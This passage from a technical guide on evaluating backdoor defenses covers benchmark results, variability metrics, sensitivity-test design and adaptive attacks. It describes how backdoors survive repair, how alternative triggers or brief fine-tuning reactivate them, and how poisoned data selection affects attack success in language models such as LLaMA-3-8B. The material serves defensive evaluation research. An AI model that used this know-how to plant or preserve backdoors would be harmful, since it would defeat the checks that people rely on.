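| Meta-Sift | 0.1–1.4% | 71% |
| BadExpert (screens inputs) | 57–69% | 77% |
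| Spectral Signatures | 84–98% | 14–16% |
| SCALE-UP | 79–100% | 17–20% |
| Trap and Replace | 2–12% | 12–15% |
| I-BAU | 0.1–4.4% | 1–2% |
| NAD | 43–50% | 0.1% |

A model that always chooses the same one of 1,000 classes has an accuracy of 0.1%. Its ASR is 100% if that class is the target and 0% otherwise. NAD's average ASR was also 50% when there was no backdoor, so its ASR on this dataset can't be used to judge backdoor removal. I-BAU's low ASR is almost as uninformative.

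Only Meta-Sift combined a low ASR with high accuracy, and its success is hard to explain. ImageNet-1K has over a million training images, so a 0.5% poisoning rate adds over 5,000 images to a target class that has little more than a thousand clean ones. If a poisoned majority defeated Meta-Sift on CIFAR-100, it should have done so on ImageNet-1K too. The same figures could arise if the models started from pretrained weights and changed little during training. Someone should check whether that happened before relying on Meta-Sift for large datasets.

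Some averages also cover different sets of runs, because several defenses ran out of time or memory and others failed in particular configurations. BadExpert's accuracy of 77% is above the average for undefended models, which suggests that some of its runs on weaker networks are missing. Two of the five attacks, AdvDoor and Narcissus, had ASRs below 2% on this dataset even without a defense, so their results cannot show whether a defense works.

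To measure how much a defense's results vary between datasets, Abad and colleagues define the mean absolute difference score (MADS). Let ASR(e, i) be the ASR after the defense in experiment e on dataset i, and let μ(e) be the mean of these values over the D datasets. With E experiments,

MADS = (1 / (E · D)) Σₑ Σᵢ |ASR(e, i) − μ(e)|

A low MADS score means that ASR is similar across datasets, though it may still be high. The three defenses with scores near zero were Trap and Replace, I-BAU and PDB, which plants a harmless backdoor to counter the attacker's. The first two lost most of their accuracy on ImageNet-1K, and PDB failed to run there. MADS is therefore useful only alongside ASR and clean accuracy.

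BackdoorBench shows a milder decline on larger datasets, with most defenses having a much lower DER on Tiny ImageNet than on the three smaller datasets. Wu and colleagues also found that lowering ASR restored fewer correct predictions as the number of classes grew. They attribute this to the larger number of possible wrong answers, but clean accuracy also limits how many correct predictions a defense can restore. An undefended clean PreAct-ResNet18 reached only 57.81% accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, so even a perfect repair would leave about 42% of triggered images misclassified. Low clean accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because recovery was also worse on GTSRB than on CIFAR-10, even though clean accuracy was higher on GTSRB.

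Wu and colleagues introduce the robust improvement rate to score recovery. It is the DER formula with the rise in robust accuracy in place of the fall in ASR.

### Detection and repeated runs

Abad and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse, Unicorn and BAN separately on ten poisoned models. The detectors found successful BadNets and AdvDoor attacks on several networks but missed successful Narcissus attacks. They worked slightly better on ResNet-18 than on the other networks. On MNIST, the AdvDoor and Narcissus attacks hardly worked, so a missed detection there is not a serious failure.

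Ten models are too few to estimate a detection rate precisely. A detector that caught all ten could still have a true detection rate as low as 74%. The test also doesn't measure false alarms on clean models, which were Unicorn's main weakness in the tests by Xu, Liu and colleagues.

Abad and colleagues repeated one experiment on removal and filtering defenses ten times, using BadNets on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18 and 0.5% poisoning. Clean accuracy was stable for most defenses, but ASR varied greatly for more than half. Comparing two defenses on a single run each can therefore rank them in the wrong order. If ASR has a standard deviation of 20 points between runs, the difference between two defenses has a standard deviation of 28 points when each is tested once, and about 9 points when each is averaged over ten runs.

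The choice of poisoned images may cause some of this variation. Wu and colleagues compared four ways of choosing them and found that the choice clearly affected ASR at a poisoning rate of 1% but had little effect at 10%. Repeated runs are therefore most important at low poisoning rates, and each run should use a new random selection of images to poison.

### The amount of clean data

The fixed 5% of clean data in BackdoorBench amounts to 250 images per class on CIFAR-10 but only 25 on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, so comparisons between datasets also vary the amount of clean data per class. This difference is unlikely to be the main reason for the low scores on Tiny ImageNet, because CIFAR-100 had equally few images per class and did not show the same decline.

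Abad and colleagues vary the poisoning rate, attack, network and dataset, but not the amount of clean data the defender has. Their results therefore don't show how much a defense's ASR or accuracy would change if the defender had 50 images instead of 500. They also criticize defenses that require clean images from the original training set, and recommend methods that can use other images from the same source.

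One TrojanZoo test used far more clean data than most defenders could collect. Pang and colleagues set aside 40% of each dataset for fine-tuning, which would be 24,000 images if the split covers all 60,000 in CIFAR-10. Retraining only the final classifier left the ASR of BadNets almost unchanged, at 72.3%. Retraining the whole model reduced it to 30.4%, but Latent Backdoor, an attack designed to survive fine-tuning, still had an ASR of 95.3%. Plain fine-tuning can therefore fail against such an attack even when clean data is plentiful.

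## Designing a sensitivity test and reading its results

Someone who has 50 trusted images, or who expects a much stronger trigger than usual, gets little help from the published benchmarks and has to run their own test. The design below is for defenses that remove a backdoor from an image classifier, and it uses CIFAR-10 as the example.

### The procedure

1. Fix the threat model. Write down what the attacker controls (the data, the training process or the finished weights) and what the defender has besides clean images, such as the suspect training set or a second model. Compare only defenses that can run under these conditions.
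2. Choose the clean-data budgets, for example 2,500, 500, 50 and 10 images. Count validation images as part of the budget, and state whether the classes are balanced.
3. Choose at least four trigger strengths for each attack, and measure the norm of the change at each one.
4. Cross the two, so that every defense runs at every combination of budget and strength.
5. Hold the poisoning rate fixed in this grid, for example at 5%. Vary it afterward in a separate series.
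6. Confirm that each attack works before applying any defense.
7. Run every defense on clean models as well.
8. Repeat everything with several training seeds and several random draws of the clean set.

The budgets range from one image per class to 5% of the training set, which Xu, Yang and colleagues describe as the typical assumption. Drawing each smaller set from the next larger one removes some noise from comparisons between budgets.

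Trigger strengths should cover the range in which a defense might start to fail. If pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a white k×k patch has an L2 norm of about k, and an unrelated pattern blended at a ratio of α has one of about 22.6α. The following strengths therefore double the L2 norm at each step and match it between the two attacks:

| White patch | Blending ratio | L2 norm of either | L1 norm of the patch | L1 norm of the blend |
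|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 0.09 | 2 | 6 | 92 |
| 4×4 | 0.18 | 4 | 24 | 184 |
| 8×8 | 0.35 | 8 | 96 | 358 |
| 16×16 | 0.71 | 16 | 384 | 727 |

I-BAU's usual L2 bound of 10 lies between the last two rows, so this range would show whether the defense gets worse once the trigger exceeds the bound. The two attacks still have very different L1 norms, so a defense that penalizes L1 may respond differently to them.

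Changing one condition at a time would miss an important kind of failure, in which two conditions together weaken a defense more than their separate effects predict. Suppose a defense leaves an attack success rate (ASR) of 3% with 2,500 clean images and a weak trigger. A strong trigger alone raises it to 10%, and cutting the clean set to ten images alone raises it to 30%. Adding the two effects predicts 37% for a strong trigger with ten images, but the true figure could be 85%.

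Abad, Krček and colleagues found that poisoning rates of 1% and 5% are the most common in the literature. Fine-tuning defenses can look much better at 10% than at 1%, so the separate series should include a low rate.

The check in step 6 matters most for weak triggers and low poisoning rates. *Pick Your Poison: Learning to Select Poison Sets for Stronger LLM Backdoor Attacks* (2026; not the paper by Lukas and Kerschbaum) reports that different random choices of poisoned examples gave ASRs from 3% to 80% in LLaMA-3-8B, even with the model, trigger, target behavior, clean data and number of poisoned examples fixed. An evaluator who drew an unlucky set could credit the defense with stopping an attack that never worked. The simplest safeguard is to set a minimum ASR, such as 80%, before the test and report any combination below it as "attack failed" instead of including it in the averages.

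Clean models show what the trigger and the defense each do when there is no backdoor. A large patch may push an ordinary model toward some class, so a perfect repair need not bring ASR to zero. Defenses can also reduce a clean model's accuracy. In the CIFAR-100 tests by Abad, Krček and colleagues, even NAD, one of the less damaging defenses, lowered the average accuracy of models without a backdoor from about 80% to 68.3%. A defender who cannot tell whether a model has a backdoor would incur this loss each time they applied the defense to a clean one.

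A sensitivity test should also vary the attacker's training settings. In its original paper, fine-pruning worked against a face-recognition backdoor with a sunglasses trigger. When Veldanda and Garg trained the same kind of backdoor with different settings, fine-pruning lowered ASR only from 99.98% to 95.97%. Testing one attack at a second learning rate can check for this problem with little extra compute.

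### Counting the runs

A small design might use two attacks, four strengths and three training seeds, which makes 24 backdoored models, plus three clean models for a total of 27. If each defense is tested on every model at four budgets, with three random draws of clean images per budget, one defense needs 27 × 4 × 3 = 324 runs, and four defenses need 1,296.

Abad, Krček and colleagues used more than 170 days of computing time for 2,798 successful experiments, or about an hour and a half each. At that average, 1,296 runs would take 79 days. CIFAR-10 should be much faster, because their experiments included ImageNet-1K, but the count is still worth reducing:

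| Design | Trained models | Runs for four defenses |
|---|---|---|
| Full grid, three draws per budget | 27 | 1,296 |
| Full grid, one draw at 2,500 and 500 images, three at 50 and 10 | 27 | 864 |
| Weakest and strongest trigger, largest and smallest budget, three draws | 15 | 360 |
| The same four corners, with one draw at 2,500 images | 15 | 240 |

The second design uses fewer runs where the choice of images probably matters least. The corner designs show whether a strong trigger and a shortage of data make each other's effects worse, but they can miss a peak at intermediate settings. An evaluator can start with the corners and add intermediate settings for any defense whose results differ between them. A defense that uses no clean images, such as CLP, needs only one run per model.

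The poisoning-rate series adds less work. Testing two more rates at one trigger strength, with two attacks and three seeds, requires 12 more models. Evaluating four defenses on these models, at two budgets with three draws each, takes 288 runs.

Training seeds are a poor place to save. Suppose ASR varies between models with a standard deviation of σ_M and between draws for the same model with one of σ_D. With M models and D draws for each, the standard error of the average is

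√(σ_M²/M + σ_D²/(M · D))

If σ_M is 15 points and σ_D is 10, three models with three draws each give a standard error of 9.3 points. Increasing the draws to ten per model lowers it only to 8.9, while nine models with one draw each lower it to 6.0. More test images would barely help, because with 9,000 triggered images and an ASR of 5%, the sampling error within a run is already only 0.2 points.

Testing a detector requires more models and fewer combinations. Three clean models are too few to reveal much about false alarms, and even if a detector raises no alarms on 20, its true false-alarm rate could still be 14%.

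### Choosing settings without seeing the trigger

Since the defender cannot measure ASR, they must use images from the clean-data budget to choose every setting, including when to stop training. The standard error of the accuracy measured on n validation images is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true accuracy. With 50 images and 90% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/50) = 0.042, or about 4 points. A defender who has only 50 images in total might use 25 for validation, which raises the standard error to 6 points and leaves 25 for the repair.

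Comparing two settings on the same images makes the estimated difference more precise if the resulting models make mostly the same mistakes. If one model is right and the other wrong on 10% of images, the standard error of the difference in accuracy on 50 images is about √(0.1/50), or 4.5 percentage points. Reducing it to one point would take 1,000 images.

Trying many settings makes small validation sets even less reliable. Suppose 20 settings all have a true accuracy of 90%. If their errors on 50 images were independent, the best would score about 97% on average by luck. In practice the settings are tested on the same images, so their errors overlap and the exaggeration is smaller, but the chosen setting will still tend to look better than it is. The evaluator should therefore report final accuracy on a large test set that was not used to choose the setting.

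Evaluators can tune a defense in three ways, and the results mean different things:

| Tuning | Basis for the settings | What the result represents |
|---|---|---|
| Default | The released code | What someone gets by running the method as supplied |
| Clean-only | The clean-data budget | What a careful defender could achieve |
| Best-case | The ASR of the attack under test | An upper limit that a defender cannot count on reaching |

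If best-case tuning does much better than clean-only tuning, the method can remove the backdoor, but the defender has no reliable way to find the right settings. Some methods probably have this problem. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026) notes that two training-time defenses, ABL and CBD, each have an important setting that is sensitive to the attack. For CBD, that setting is how long to train a first model that is supposed to learn the backdoor.

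Comparisons should either use default settings for every defense or give each one equal tuning effort, as Abad, Krček and colleagues recommend. If a new defense gets 50 tuning trials and its competitors get none, the results reflect both the tuning and the defense.

One rule that needs only clean data is to use the strongest setting that keeps clean accuracy acceptable. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) uses this rule for OrthoPurify, a defense for models that process images and text. The defender starts with a ten-dimensional subspace and reduces the number of dimensions only if performance on clean data drops noticeably, because using fewer could leave some of the backdoor in place. With 50 validation images, only a drop of several points is noticeable, so the rule should state the allowed loss.

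A defender can also plant their own backdoor and tune against it, as Lukas and Kerschbaum did with a BadNets trigger. This still counts as clean-only tuning, because the defender made the triggered examples from trusted data. *CSO-LLM* (2026) does something similar for a detector of backdoored language models. It fine-tunes several copies of the suspect model on clean text and others with a known trigger. It then chooses the setting that detects the most planted backdoors while flagging fewer than 10% of the clean copies.

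But if the suspect model already has a backdoor, the "clean" copies probably have it too. A correct alarm on one of them would count as a false alarm, and tuning could favor settings that miss the real backdoor. A defender who has a model known to be clean can avoid this problem by using copies of that model instead. Confirming a false-alarm rate below 10% with 95% confidence would require testing at least 29 clean models and getting no alarms.

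Removing a planted backdoor also doesn't guarantee that a defense will remove the real one. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) tested this with a retrieval model, which finds documents for a search query. The defense planted a second backdoor and then trained it away. With 512 training pairs, the planted backdoor's success rate rose to 100% and then fell to 0%, but the original backdoor remained. The method was designed for image classifiers, so a poor adaptation to retrieval may partly explain this result. Even so, tuning against several planted triggers of different shapes and strengths is safer than tuning against one. The defender can choose the setting with the lowest worst-case ASR, then keep it fixed for all further tests.

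### Scoring across budgets

Suppose a defense leaves ASRs of 5%, 8%, 40% and 90% with 2,500, 500, 50 and 10 clean images, respectively. The mean is 35.75%. The values differ from it by 30.75, 27.75, 4.25 and 54.25 points, so the mean absolute deviation is 29.25 points. This is the same calculation as MADS, applied to budgets instead of datasets.

The following table compares this defense, A, with three other invented ones. Before any defense, the model has 93% accuracy and a 99% ASR.

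| Defense | ASR at 2,500, 500, 50 and 10 images | Clean accuracy at the same budgets | Mean ASR | Deviation (points) | Worst ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5%, 8%, 40%, 90% | 92%, 91%, 88%, 80% | 35.75% | 29.25 | 90% |
| B | 95% at every budget | 93% at every budget | 95% | 0 | 95% |
| C | 10%, 12%, 15%, 19% | 92%, 91%, 88%, 80% | 14% | 3 | 19% |
| D | 0% at every budget | 10% at every budget | 0% | 0 | 0% |

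B is perfectly consistent because it hardly affects the backdoor. D has the best possible score in all three ASR columns, but its model assigns every image to the same non-target class. Like MADS, the deviation is useful only alongside the mean ASR, the worst case and clean accuracy. It also doesn't depend on the order of the results, so A would have the same deviation if its ASR rose from 5% to 90% as the clean set grew.

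Noise alone can produce a sizable deviation. If the true ASR is the same at all four budgets but single runs have a standard deviation of 20 points, the expected deviation is about 14 points. Averaging nine independent runs at each budget would lower it to about 5 points.

A defender usually wants to know how many clean images are enough. One way to answer is to report the smallest sufficient budget, which is the smallest tested budget at which both of these limits hold, there and at every larger tested budget:

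- ASR is at most a.
- The loss of clean accuracy is at most b.

This measure is a proposal, not an established standard. The closest precedent is from Lukas and Kerschbaum, who require a repaired model to have an ASR of at most 5% and an accuracy loss of at most two points. Requiring the limits to also hold at larger budgets keeps one lucky result with ten images from determining the answer.

The choice of limits can change which defense looks better:

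| Limits | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR at most 10%, accuracy loss at most 3 points | 500 | None | 2,500 | None |
| ASR at most 20%, accuracy loss at most 5 points | 500 | None | 50 | None |

A needs fewer images than C under the strict limits and more under the loose ones. The evaluator should therefore set the limits before seeing the results, based on what the application can tolerate. An ASR limit of 5% makes no sense if a clean model already assigns 8% of triggered images to the target class.

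The result also depends on how the test combines repeated runs. An average ASR of 9% might come from nine runs near 9%, or from eight near zero and one near 80%. A stricter rule requires every run to meet both limits. Even if nine independent runs all pass, that result is compatible with a true failure rate of 28%.

The smallest sufficient budget is most informative when reported separately for each trigger strength. A defense that needs 50 images at an L2 norm of 2 and 2,500 at a norm of 16 is sensitive to both conditions, and a single average would hide this. The exact minimum is still unknown, because a defense that fails at 50 images and succeeds at 500 might also succeed at 100.

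Plotting results over many budgets narrows that gap. *Kill it with FIRE* (2026) plots its defense's accuracy on triggered CIFAR-10 images against the number of clean samples, and for most attacks accuracy levels off at about ten samples. But FIRE works while the model is in use and also learns from inputs that a separate detector has flagged as triggered. The plotted accuracy is for the tenth such input. A fair comparison should therefore list the flagged inputs as well as the clean samples, since the defense needs both.

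### Testing beyond the training trigger

A removal defense may weaken the model's response to one trigger and leave it vulnerable to others. The easiest check is to use stronger triggers at test time than in training, as an attacker might. For example, after repairing a model backdoored with a 4×4 patch, the evaluator can also measure ASR with 8×8 and 16×16 patches. This requires more test images but no further repairs.

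Patterns other than the original trigger may also activate the backdoor. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, showed this for patch triggers in classifiers that had not been defended. Without knowing the original trigger, they designed new patches from a handful of images. These patches also worked on other test images, and were about as effective as the original or more so. Clean classifiers did not respond to patches made in the same way, which is good evidence that the new patches exploited the backdoor.

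*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch et al., 2026) extends the argument to repaired models. It argues that backdoor training creates a region of the network's feature space that leads to the target class, and that the original trigger is only one of many ways to reach it. If a defense disables that trigger but leaves the region in place, an attacker can still reach the region with a different change to the image.

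To find the region, they average the features of clean images and of triggered images and take the direction from one average to the other. For a CIFAR-10 model with a BadNets backdoor, moving the features of clean images along this direction raised the average probability of the target class from about 7% to nearly 100%. They then search for a small change to each image that makes the model choose the target class and moves the features the same way. The table shows the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 after two defenses:

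| Attack | Original trigger after BAN | Alternative triggers after BAN | Original trigger after NAD | Alternative triggers after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.73% | 80.88% | 8.92% | 63.38% |
| WaNet | 8.58% | 81.96% | 10.37% | 68.06% |
| Blended | 9.44% | 87.48% | 7.86% | 79.11% |
| Input-aware | 21.13% | 74.22% | 10.43% | 85.02% |

The paper's introduction mentions success rates above 90% after defenses, but these eight results range from 63% to 87%. A shortage of clean data doesn't explain these results, because BAN had clean images equal to 5% of the training set, and NAD had a teacher trained on the whole unpoisoned dataset, which is much more clean data than most defenders have.

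These results show that the repaired models are easy to attack, but not how much of the weakness comes from the backdoor. The search adjusts the change to each image separately, as an ordinary adversarial attack does, and such attacks often work on clean models too. Abad, Franch and colleagues did not run the optimized search on clean models. They tested those models only with the original triggers, which succeeded about 10% of the time. Their search favors the backdoor's direction, but it also rewards any change that produces the target class. They report that a standard attack that did not favor this direction had similar success rates and similar alignment with it.

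In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) searched for changes that would reactivate a removed backdoor. Their first version found changes that also worked on clean models, so they had to add a penalty to discourage such changes. An evaluator should therefore run the same search on both a clean model and the repaired one. If the search succeeds on 80% of images with the repaired model and 75% with the clean one, there is little evidence of a remaining backdoor.

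Their main experiment is stronger evidence that repairs leave part of the backdoor in the model. They fine-tuned repaired models for five passes over 1,000 images, only a few of which carried the original trigger. All the defenses they tested lost much of their effect. ASR recovered by about 82% on average after ANP and 85% after FST, although both had reduced it to low levels. Clean models trained on the same kind of data kept a low ASR, so the few triggered images were not enough to plant a new backdoor.

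ASR also stayed low in models repaired with the real trigger and correct labels, a method Min, Qin and colleagues call exact purification. A defender could not normally use this method, but it shows that a more thorough repair is possible. It moved the model further from its backdoored state than the other defenses did. The researchers' own defense, Path-Aware Minimization, tries to do the same without the real trigger.

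Abad, Franch and colleagues tried a similar repair by training models on correctly labeled images containing the original trigger, but alternative triggers often still worked. The two findings are compatible because retraining on the original trigger and searching for a new change to each image test different weaknesses. A successful search could partly reflect ordinary adversarial vulnerability, which exact purification was not meant to remove.

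Retuning on triggered images measures how much of the backdoor remains. It doesn't measure the immediate danger, because an attacker would need to change the model's weights or poison the data that someone uses to update it to exploit what remains. For a model that will never change after deployment, tests with stronger and alternative triggers are more relevant.

### Adaptive attacks

The attacks in the grid are fixed in advance, but a real attacker may know which defense to expect. An evaluation should therefore include at least one adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defense. In the survey by Abad, Krček and colleagues, about 67% of the defense papers at security conferences considered such an attacker, compared with about 55% at AI conferences.

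The attacker should know the method, its usual settings and the size of the clean set, but not which images the defender will draw. The attack must also stay within the threat model and meet the usual requirements, including high clean accuracy and a stated poisoning rate. If the attacker can only poison data, an attack that needs control of training doesn't count against the defense, although it may deserve a separate test.

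A useful adaptive attack targets the assumption the defense depends on. Veldanda and Garg give the example of ABS, which assumes that a single neuron can activate the backdoor and failed on a model whose backdoor needed two features to appear together. Similarly, a trigger outside the search limit tests a defense that limits the size of its search. An attack intended to survive the defense when the clean set is small tests one that relies on a few clean images.

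Adaptive tests should cover both ends of the range of trigger strengths, because a larger trigger can help a defender against a fixed attack but can also help an attacker who knows the defense. They should also include the smallest budget at which the defense is claimed to work. If the adaptive attack fails, the report should state how much effort went into it, because one failed attack does not show that the defense is secure.

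### Misleading results and how to check them

| Misleading result | How it shows | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The attack never worked | ASR is low even without a defense | Report ASR before the defense, and exclude attacks below a preset minimum |
| The defense ruined the model | ASR is very low or very high, and accuracy is close to guessing | Report clean accuracy and how often the model predicts each class |
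| The defense is consistent because it does nothing | The deviation is near zero, but ASR is high | Report the mean and worst ASR with the deviation |
| The evaluator used ASR to choose settings | Results get much worse with clean-only tuning | Fix the settings before measuring ASR |
| The defender had more clean data than stated | Validation images or a separately trained teacher are missing from the count | Count every trusted example used for any purpose |
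| A lucky draw of images made a small budget look sufficient | ASR or accuracy changes greatly with a new draw | Repeat over several draws and models, and report the spread |
| A stronger trigger seems to help or hurt, but another condition also changed | Poisoning rate or test strength differs between rows | Vary one of them at a time outside the main grid |
| An average improves because a difficult attack dropped out | The number of attacks or runs differs between columns | Compare only attacks tested under every condition |
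| A removed backdoor is only dormant | ASR returns after brief training on a few triggered images | Give a clean model the same training |
| The repair works only against the trigger used in training | ASR rises with stronger triggers | Test each repaired model over the full range of strengths |
| An alternative trigger is an ordinary adversarial attack | The same search also works on clean models | Report success on clean and repaired models together |
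| A detector catches every backdoor by flagging almost everything | The results include no clean models | Report false alarms on at least 20 clean models |
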